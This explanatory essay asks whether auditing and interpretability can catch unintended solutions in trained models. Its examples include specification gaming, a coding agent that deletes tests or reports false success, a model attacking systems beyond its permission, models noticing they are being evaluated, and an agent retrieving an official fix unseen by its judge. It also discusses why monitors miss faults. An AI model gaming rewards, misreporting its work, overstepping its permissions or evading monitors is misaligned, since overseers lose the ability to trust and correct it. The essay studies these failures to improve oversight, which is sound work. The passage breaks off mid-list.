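# Can interpretability or auditing detect unintended solutions that a system's own designers cannot recognise?

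## What counts as an unintended solution, and what it takes to recognise one

A machine learning model can do well on its task by means that its designers never intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Both faults are obvious once somebody looks. Harder cases arise when no expert understands the model's method. The model scores well, but the designers cannot tell whether its method is a discovery or a defect. They might get help from auditing, which is the systematic testing of a model, often by an outside party, or from interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal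 computation. Whether either can catch a solution that the designers could not recognise depends a good deal on what recognising one involves.

### How training selects a model

A model's parameters are the many adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting these numbers to improve an objective function, a formula that measures how well the model is doing. A typical procedure runs the model on examples, computes the score, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats, without checking whether the model is doing what its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the score is a reward, and actions that led to high reward become more likely.

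Training searches for a behaviour π that earns a high reward, R(π). The calculation does not include U(π), which is how much the designers would value that behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with formalising this risk: a reward function is hackable when optimising R can lower U, and most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

The specification, as used here, is everything that defines success for a training process or a checker, including the reward, the data labels, the tests, the environment and any formal statement. The intent is what the designers wanted, including what they never wrote down. Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that should carry a mug across a room. Its designers want it to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking anything, but the specification they write may be a formula that encourages distance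 from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or a wrong destination. The robot's behaviour can depart from both the intent and the specification. Validation checks whether the specification matches the intent, and verification checks whether the system meets the specification.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind recount an experiment in which a system passed verification but would have failed validation. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, counted only while the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks would have raised that face one block above the table. The agent instead turned the red block upside down on the table, which raised the face to about the same height and was much easier than lifting and placing the block. The reward formula did not require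 the bottom face to point downwards and rest on the blue block, because no designer would think to mention those conditions to a person.

### Unintended, as opposed to wrong, deceptive or surprising

In *MONA*, a paper about a training method of that name, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as high reward gained "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". Reward hacking, which many writers also call specification gaming, is the kind of unintended solution that comes from training on a reward. The same test works for other kinds of training, so an unintended solution is learned behaviour that scores well under the specification but that the designers would reject if they understood it.

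The last four words of the definition matter most because they allow a solution to be unintended even when its designers are delighted with it. They also raise a difficulty that the definition does not settle. When a strategy is far beyond the designers' understanding, it is not obvious what they would want once they understood it, since understanding it might change what they want.

A plain error differs from an unintended solution because it lowers the score. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy task in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails on the training pictures, and a rule that memorises those pictures fails on new ones of the same kind. But in this data stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so a rule based on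 position works on both sets, and an ordinary network learned exactly that. Position here is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The rule fails only when someone moves the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", since the network could not have learned from the data that it was meant to use shape.

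An unintended solution can give the right answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. One puzzle called for the colour in the middle of a row. An Anthropic model, which received the colours as numbers, proposed finding the rarest numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and produced the correct output. Beger and colleagues class such rules as "correct-unintended" and say they do not consider them mistakes. However, the rules defeat the purpose of the puzzles, which was to elicit humanlike abstractions.

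An unintended solution does not require deceit either. In another experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a simulated hand learned to grasp objects from the judgements of people who watched it on a screen. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the viewers into seeing a grasp. The training is enough to explain this, since postures that looked right earned approval. To deceive deliberately, a system has to represent that its overseers would object, or that what it tells them is false, and act to keep them from finding out. A deceptive model may also have an unintended solution to hide.

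That leaves surprise. Whether the designers expected a solution and whether they want it are separate questions.

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The arm lifts the red block and sets it on the blue one | A coding agent deletes the tests it should pass |
| Unexpected | A program designs an optics experiment that its author thought impossible | The arm flips the red block |

Inspectors can prepare for cases that are expected and unwanted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known tricks of coding agents, such as changing or deleting tests, writing special code for the test inputs, and exiting early while reporting success, and an auditor can search for each of them. The optics case comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 anecdotes. The physicist Mario Krenn let a program combine standard laboratory components to find complex forms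 of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He had worked out that the parts allowed entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but a week later the program had found ten.

A good solution that nobody expected and an unintended one can look the same until someone works out what happened. Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts, at the other. They concede that there is no objective way to distinguish between them. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues note that when the reward is imperfect, an incomprehensible strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has reached a situation where the reward is wrong.

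### Noticing, describing, judging

To tell those readings apart, an inspector has to notice that something is there, describe it, and judge it against the designers' intent. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

Amazon once trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had hired. Rudner and Toner report that engineers took several months to discover that it marked down phrases like "women's chess club captain". Once they had noticed this, the rest was easy. In an anecdote from Geirhos and colleagues, experimenters noticed a real ability in rats but misdescribed it. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was remarkable given how poorly rats see colour, but they were smelling the paint.

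Dharna and colleagues report an unintended solution that the researchers never fully described. A program learned to push two simulated robots and earned reward for the gap between their scores. It appeared to push one harder than the other, which ruined the training. The researchers saw the pattern and knew they did not want it, but never fully established how the program told the robots apart.

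Judging whether a solution is unintended often depends on facts that nobody put into the specification. In another of the anecdotes, a controller learned to hold plasma stable in a fusion reactor by using coils that serve a different purpose. The physicists who ran the reactor were impressed, but they knew the machine well enough to see that the mechanical strain might break it, and they asked the team not to do it again.

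It also matters how far a solution is from being caught. Take an invented model that reads vibration recordings and predicts which bridges need repair:

- Its solution is unnoticed if nobody has looked. The model goes by the length of the recording, because crews record for longer at bridges that already worry them, and no one has ever compared the two.
- It is unrecognised if people have looked and not seen it. Engineers study the predictions for a month and miss a faint hum, peculiar to one make of sensor, that any of them would identify if a colleague pointed it out.
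- It is unrecognisable if people could not see it even with the evidence in front of them. The engineers have the model's exact pattern on paper, thousands of terms long, and nothing known about metal fatigue tells them whether it tracks decay in the steel or a habit of whoever kept the repair records.

More effort resolves the first condition and sometimes the second. The third depends on who is looking and when. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor to see that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never heard of. If nobody had already developed that technique, understanding the program's solution might have taken years.

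### Inspection from outside and from inside

External inspection, also called black-box auditing, needs access only to a system's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe an auditor who designs inputs, queries the system and analyses the outputs. The outputs also include the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer, if the developer reveals it. Because such an audit does not examine the model's internals, it can still be used when developers change the architecture, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses.

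Internal inspection, or white-box auditing, needs access to the model's weights (most of its parameters) and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Casper and colleagues also include gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would alter another, and the ability to train the model further. Most interpretability work needs this access. One interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each feature. Casper and colleagues treat access to training data, source code and documentation as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties often get only black-box access to the leading systems, at the developer's discretion.

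Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much extra access to a model helps an auditor. The lowest level of access was the model's output. The next added the raw scores behind the output, and further levels opened the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. At each level they trained a small network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. More queries and a larger probe mattered more for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Opening the hidden layer nearest the output was the crucial step for detecting lies by language models, but further access did not always help with types of lie absent from the probe's training data.

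These results concern properties that an auditor can already name. Every probe was trained on replies that somebody had labelled as lies or not before the audit began, which is impossible for a solution that nobody can recognise. Researchers who test auditors with a planted behaviour, one they deliberately trained into a model, also know the answer beforehand.

### The sceptical argument

The doubt about inspection can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

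1. Training keeps whatever scores well under the specification.
2. Some high-scoring solutions use information or strategies that no person has.
3. To detect an unintended solution, an inspector must notice it, describe it and judge it against the intent.
4. Each of these steps depends on human knowledge.

Hence some unintended solutions pass every inspection, external or internal.

The first premise is the safest. *Coding or Cheating?* states that training reinforces a behaviour that violates the intent of a reward "just as it would reinforce a real solution". Training can only reinforce behaviours that its search finds, and a weak algorithm might never have tried flipping the block. But Krakovna and colleagues expect better algorithms to find more intricate solutions to the same faulty specification.

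On the second premise, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and AlphaGo showed that training can find strategies outside it. A thought experiment in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the same possibility for prediction. People who have machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. The model might well represent something equivalent to mass or gravity in its activations. This would be latent knowledge, meaning information a model uses internally but does not report, and no one in that world could ask for it by name. The sceptic's argument also requires that some of the solutions outside the spotlight are unintended, which is hard to rule out when rewards are imperfect.

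The third premise is slightly too strong, because a partial description can be enough to reject a solution. The designers of the program that pushed robots about rejected its behaviour without a full account of how it worked. The sceptic can accept this correction, because even a partial description has to include whatever makes the solution objectionable.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading, that an inspector needs some knowledge, is surely true but does not imply the conclusion. The strong reading, that an inspector needs the very knowledge the solution exploits, does imply it, but the fusion case counts against this reading. The physicists objected to the coils because of what they knew about mechanical strain, even though they had not known that the coils could steady the plasma. Farquhar and colleagues would reply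 that inspectors cannot generally count on such luck. They expect AI capabilities eventually to exceed people's ability to detect failures reliably, and Dharna and colleagues likewise warn that people may be unable to judge models more expert than themselves.

There are also ways to make the steps depend less on what people know at the start. People might get a model to report its latent knowledge, or learn the missing concepts from it, as Krenn did from his program. Scalable oversight methods, which help people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually use other AI systems. The sceptic can answer that a person still has to decide whether to believe the report, the lesson or the assistant. The two sides disagree about how much knowledge that decision takes, and whether it takes less than the original judgement would have.

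## Learned solutions that experts could not recognise or explain

The sceptic's second premise was that some high-scoring solutions use information or strategies that no person has. Several learned solutions have baffled experts, but some support this premise more than others. If one well-chosen test makes a solution obvious, the experts had merely failed to recognise it. A solution that people still do not understand after years of study is stronger evidence for the premise.

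### A circuit that its wiring diagram did not explain

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, breeds the next generation from the better ones and adds random changes. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he scored every candidate on a real chip, a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two. Many people thought this could not be done, because the circuit had no clock or outside components to time the signal and each cell reacts within nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude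 faster than the tones repeat.

After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then looked for the cells it depended on, using a program that held randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each one constant if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the wiring diagram they could not affect it. Yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, and one was essential even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

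Thompson noticed the effect and located it, but he did not explain how it worked. His complete access to the design was not enough, because the diagram treats the cells as logic gates, while evolution had selected circuits by the voltage the physical chip produced. A neural network on ordinary digital hardware is easier in this respect, because its weights and inputs almost completely determine its output.

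Thompson could still judge the circuit without fully understanding how it worked. He warmed the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked across the 10-degree range it had evolved in but made errors outside it. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson wanted evolution to exploit the physics of silicon, so the solution was still an intended one for him, but a manufacturer who needed the same design to work on every chip would have had good reason to reject it.

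A later experiment with evolved hardware produced an unintended solution that could be fully explained. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its output fluctuated when viewed on an oscilloscope. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond scoring window to pass for an oscillation.

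### Image patterns that people cannot see

The circuits relied on physics that the diagram omitted, but people can also miss relevant information that is in plain view in an image. Dharna and colleagues collected an anecdote about CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture. In 2017, Chu and colleagues trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into photographs that matched the originals. The designers wanted the system to learn what buildings and roads look like in each format, but it encoded the details of the photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

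People could not see the pattern, but they could see its effects. In one case, a white roof with black dots became a plain grey patch on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. Since the dots were not visible on the map, the image had to contain that detail in some other form. The hard step was noticing this, and comparing the original photograph with the reconstruction was enough to do so.

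Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether ordinary image classifiers also rely on patterns that people cannot see. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong answer, and many regarded this as a simple malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation:

1. They trained a classifier on ordinary labelled photographs.
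2. For each training photograph they picked a class at random and changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier assigned the photograph to that class. A dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the classifier now answered "cat".
3. They gave the photograph the new label, so the altered dog went into the new dataset as a cat. Most of the labels in this dataset look wrong to a person.
4. They trained a second classifier from scratch on the new dataset alone.
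5. They tested the second classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The second classifier did far better than chance. The visible content of its training images was unrelated to their labels, so it must have learned from the slight changes. Those changes could help it classify ordinary photographs only if similar patterns occur naturally in them and correlate with the correct class. In another version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that every image of a dog, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible content then consistently matched the wrong class, but the classifier still beat chance on the true labels.

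Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. The experiment shows that classifiers can learn from such features, though it does not describe any of them in terms a person would recognise. People cannot see these features, but that does not make them spurious, since they also predict the class of new photographs. Whether they are unintended depends on whether the designers wanted only accurate labels or also wanted the classifier to rely on the features that people use.

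### Race in medical images

Radiology offers the sceptic a stronger candidate, because the people who could not see the signal were specialists in reading the images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They report that radiologists widely believe this is almost impossible, though they did not test radiologists on the task.

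Gichoya and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The networks did well on several kinds of image, including chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. The researchers then tried to explain the result by predicting race from other patient data, and by damaging the images to see when the networks could no longer predict it.

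| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the dataset it was trained on | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other datasets | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
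| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

Predictions based on the obvious explanations were all far less accurate than predictions from the full X-ray. In the most surprising test, a high-pass filter removed the large shapes in each image and left the fine texture. The networks still performed well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

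Attempts to locate the signal within the image also failed. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made almost no difference, and a single square often worked nearly as well as the whole image, although the bottom-centre square gave an AUC of only 0.60. The team also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Covering the highlighted areas reduced accuracy but left it well above chance. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible.

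Later research partly explains how models predict race from X-rays. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a model can do so from an X-ray's histogram alone, which counts the pixels of each shade of grey and discards all structure. Gichoya and colleagues had tested a similar cue, the average brightness of different tissues, but got an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. The same 2026 paper identifies the position from which the X-ray was taken as another major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes differences between sets of X-rays in words to compare images of White and Asian patients, and attributed most of the predictive performance to non-biological confounders.

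*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered versions of X-rays that a race classifier would score differently. The ribs and other bones became more conspicuous as the predicted probability that the patient was Black rose. That seems to conflict with the clipping test, but Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that some bone might have remained visible. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* concluded that models predicted race from heart ultrasound through known confounders. Those predictions were less accurate than the ones from X-rays and transferred poorly between institutions, so the explanation may not carry over to X-rays. The networks probably combine several cues, which would explain why removing one at a time had so little effect.

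Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so a network that did so was working as intended. The unintended solution would be for a diagnostic model to use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. To look for this, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, which they took as a sign that the network had learned information about race without being trained to.

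The result looks weaker when compared with a proper baseline. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* found that diagnostic models encoded race to a similar degree as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so training on diagnosis had added little if any racial encoding. A model can also contain information that it does not use. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier studies that found unequal performance between racial groups, but their own study did not look for new disparities.

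An auditor can notice such a disparity without finding the cue by comparing a model's errors across patients whose race is on record, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend. But the auditor needs those records, and somebody has to suspect that race matters. Radiologists who see only the image could not detect the disparity.

### Two surprises in Go

In the race study, nobody could explain how a successful model worked. With AlphaGo's Move 37, experts also doubted that the move was a success. DeepMind's program played it in 2016 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the program, on why the move shocked people. Players learn to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Some thought the person placing the stones for the program had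 made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match paused, and the group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

Everyone could see AlphaGo's move, but the experts could not judge whether it was good. Go's exact rules gave them some evidence, because they determine who wins, and AlphaGo won the game. One win does not prove that a particular move was good, but Go players later studied the program's ideas and adopted some of them, and researchers have extracted new concepts from its successor AlphaZero. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, points to a 2023 paper that found human play had improved as a result.

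The same collection includes a similar case from poker. In 2017 the program Libratus defeated top professionals using bets many times larger than the money already on the table, a tactic professionals associated with bad players. They lost even though they received a record at the end of each day of every hand the program had held. Many professionals have since adopted the tactic. In both games, a clear result showed that expert opinion had been wrong.

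However, exact rules do not guarantee that a program has learned to play well in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it can no longer be saved. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version with almost no look-ahead and 973 of 1,000 against a version that ran 4,096 search steps per move.

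Years of expert play had not revealed this weakness, because good players have little reason to build such positions. The difficulty was in noticing it. Once the adversary had produced examples, people could understand the trick and easily see that it worked, since KataGo lost.

Understanding the weakness did not make it easy to remove. After KataGo trained against the attack, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a version with minimal search and none of 400 against one that searched more deeply. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it beat the updated networks too. It still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

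### Scores that looked like progress

The cases that Dharna and colleagues added in 2026 are mostly less mysterious than these. Their collection covers both older and recent experiments, and 16 of its 26 anecdotes are researchers' own accounts, documented for the first time. In several, the solution went unnoticed because the score was rising and nobody had yet looked at the behaviour.

Researchers trained agents to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to win. As rewards rose, the team thought the agents were learning to fight.

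Another agent had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the text-based adventure game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then looked like other characters, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly, as Krakovna and colleagues would expect of a better algorithm.

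Any experienced player could have recognised either trick by watching a few games, so these cases provide little evidence about the limits of human understanding. But they do show how long people can go without checking how a system plays when its score is good.

### Unrecognised or unrecognisable?

Sorted by what stood in the way, the cases give the sceptic less support than their reputation suggests.

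| Case | Hardest step | What brought it to light | What people know now |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft and NetHack agents | Noticing | Watching the games | The whole trick |
| Evolved radio | Noticing | An oscilloscope, then analysis of the circuit | The whole trick |
| CycleGAN's faint pattern | Noticing | Detail that returned from a blank patch | Where the detail was stored |
| KataGo's weakness | Noticing | An opponent trained to beat it | How to exploit it, but not how to remove it reliably |
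| Move 37 | Judging | The result of the game and later study | Why such moves can be good |
| Thompson's circuit | Describing | Fixing cells one at a time | Which cells matter, with two possible mechanisms |
| Race in X-rays | Describing | Training networks on recorded race | Several partial cues |
| Non-robust features | Describing | Training on relabelled images | That they exist and predict the class |

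In the first five cases, people understood the solution, or at least its weakness, once they had the right evidence. No one has fully described Thompson's circuit or the race networks, but doing so may be possible. Thompson named two physical mechanisms that further measurements might have distinguished. The race cue seemed impossible to isolate in 2022, but later researchers made more progress with different tests.

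Non-robust features are the best candidates for solutions that people cannot recognise. A researcher can display the exact change to every pixel, and a viewer still will not see why it should mean "cat". Even so, the relabelling experiment showed that these features existed and were useful, so people noticed them without being able to describe them well enough to judge any one feature.

This evidence is biased because it includes only cases that somebody eventually caught. A solution that passed every test and still looks like good performance would not be included. The cases therefore support a limited form of the second premise, which is that training finds solutions that experts fail to recognise, sometimes for years. They do not show how many such solutions remain in use.

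## What testing from the outside can rule out

An auditor who runs a model many times and finds nothing wrong can put an upper limit on how often it fails, without examining its internals. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the situations the model will encounter in use, and if whoever checks the outputs can tell a bad one from a good one. A solution that the model's designers cannot recognise breaks the second condition, and often the first.

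### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of the situations it will meet, and an auditor draws n of those situations independently at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the largest value they keep is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 0.03% of the time.

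This calculation assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that reviewers recognise only a share s of the bad outputs and let the rest through. A test now reveals a failure with probability p × s, so the clean record limits only that product to 3/n. The limit on the failure rate itself becomes

p ≤ 3/(n·s).

| Share of bad outputs that reviewers recognise | Highest failure rate compatible with 10,000 clean tests |
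|---|---|
| All | 0.03% |
| One in ten | 0.3% |
| One in a hundred | 3% |
| One in a thousand | 30% |
| None | 100% |

If reviewers recognise one bad output in a hundred, the auditor needs a million tests with no detected failures to bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 0.03%. If they recognise none, no number of tests helps, because even a model whose outputs were all bad would pass every test.

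Results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate the correction. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, its new flagship model, and had a monitoring system grade any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and none at level 4, which means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor perfect, the 3/n rule would limit level-4 behaviour to about 0.006% of such tasks. If the monitor recognised only one such plan in a hundred, the limit would be about 0.6%. OpenAI claims neither figure, and reports that level 4 has only ever appeared as a false alarm or in artificial cases made to check the monitor. It can therefore measure s only for artificial plans.

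### Why nobody knows what the judges miss

To measure s, an auditor shows the reviewers outputs already known to be bad and counts how many they catch. This works when something other than the reviewers' opinion identifies the bad outputs, such as a bug that crashes a program or a fault that the auditor planted. The auditor can't collect examples of a solution that nobody can recognise, because nobody knows which outputs are bad. Examples sometimes become available later, as when a bridge that a model rated as sound begins to crack, but only if the fault eventually has visible effects.

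The value of s also depends on the kind of fault. Reviewers may catch 99% of one kind and none of another, and a high average then hides the kind they miss. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. A hundred reviewers who each recognise 1% of bad outputs would together catch about 63% if they did so independently, but still only 1% if they all had the same blind spot. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks and look at the same evidence are likely to be closer to the second case.

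Whether a judge catches a trick can also depend on a single piece of information. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to fix a bug in a program. The agent ran "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, and retrieved the official fix from the project's history. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and asked whether anything was suspicious, it called the command "a routine investigation step". Once they described the trick, the same model flagged the action immediately. This is only one example, but it shows that a judge can miss a particular trick until somebody describes it. The model was able to recognise this one, since a sentence of explanation was enough.

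### Tests that auditors can imagine

The 3/n rule also depends on random sampling from the situations the model will encounter. Auditors often write tests for the failures they can think of instead. Ten thousand clean results then limit the failure rate only for the kinds of situations the auditors thought to test, and an unintended solution that nobody anticipated may be visible only in others.

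Two evaluations tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task, and their results differed sharply. In the first, OpenAI used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into target software, and placed a second, easier prize on nearby infrastructure that the agents had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that infrastructure, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In the second, the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI warns that its own result does not establish that Astra would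 respect every boundary.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute could not tell whether Astra attacked targets in the simulation because it suspected they were not real.

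Auditors can find failures they hadn't thought of by having a program search for inputs that make the model fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind tried this on agents that navigate mazes. On average the agents performed as well as people, and random sampling almost never produced a maze that defeated them, but the search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. In other tests, the search took minutes to uncover failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

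A search for failures can show that they exist but not how common they are, because it deliberately picks unusual inputs. It also needs a signal to follow. One of DeepMind's methods looked for situations where the agent would earn little reward, which works for an agent that gets lost. An unintended solution earns a high reward, so this search would steer away from it. Researchers can also extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in any practical test, but they too must first decide what counts as a failure.

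Auditors can also vary one input and plot how the model's average output changes. They have to choose which input to vary, and an average can hide opposite effects in two groups of people. Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, argues that methods like this, which do not use a model's internal structure, have severe limitations, and questions whether audits should rely on them when the stakes are high and the parties disagree about values or have conflicting interests.

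### Checking every input

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to prevent an auditor from checking everything instead of relying on samples. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a particular word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

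But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, including ones that accept inputs of any length and may never stop. A trained network with fixed weights and a limited input size is one specific program that always finishes, so an auditor could in principle feed it every possible input and record every answer.

Testing every possible input would take too long. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, and every additional pixel doubles the number. Some methods use the network's structure to avoid checking inputs one by one, but the known exact methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

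Formal verification gives a guarantee with less computation by treating many inputs at once. One technique that Kohli and colleagues describe starts with a range for each input number and calculates, layer by layer, the range each later number must fall within. For example, if a single unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. This one short calculation proves that the result is positive for every combination of a and b in those ranges. In a large network, the ranges can become too wide to prove a true property. But when the method produces a proof, no input in the starting ranges can violate the property.

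Somebody has to state a property before anyone can prove it, and choosing the right property is a separate problem. "The answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a certain amount" is precise enough to prove, but "the model solves the task as intended" is not. A proof that the Lego arm always satisfies its reward formula would have held for the flipped block too.

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor would still need a judge. Checking every input would remove the uncertainty of sampling, but it would not change s. The auditor would have a complete table of the network's answers but no way to tell which ones were bad.

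### Looking for differences instead of known faults

An auditor may not have to name the fault in advance. If an unintended solution makes a model behave differently from other models, or differently on one set of tasks than on another, the auditor can look for the difference and ask afterwards what it means. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool released in April 2026, on this idea. It works on records of AI agents carrying out tasks:

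1. The user sorts the records into at least two groups, such as different models on the same tasks or one model on two kinds of task.
2. The tool splits each record into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
3. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, so that similar actions in different projects get similar descriptions.
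4. A second model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and similar summaries get similar lists. The tool then flattens these lists into a two-dimensional map with one point for each action.
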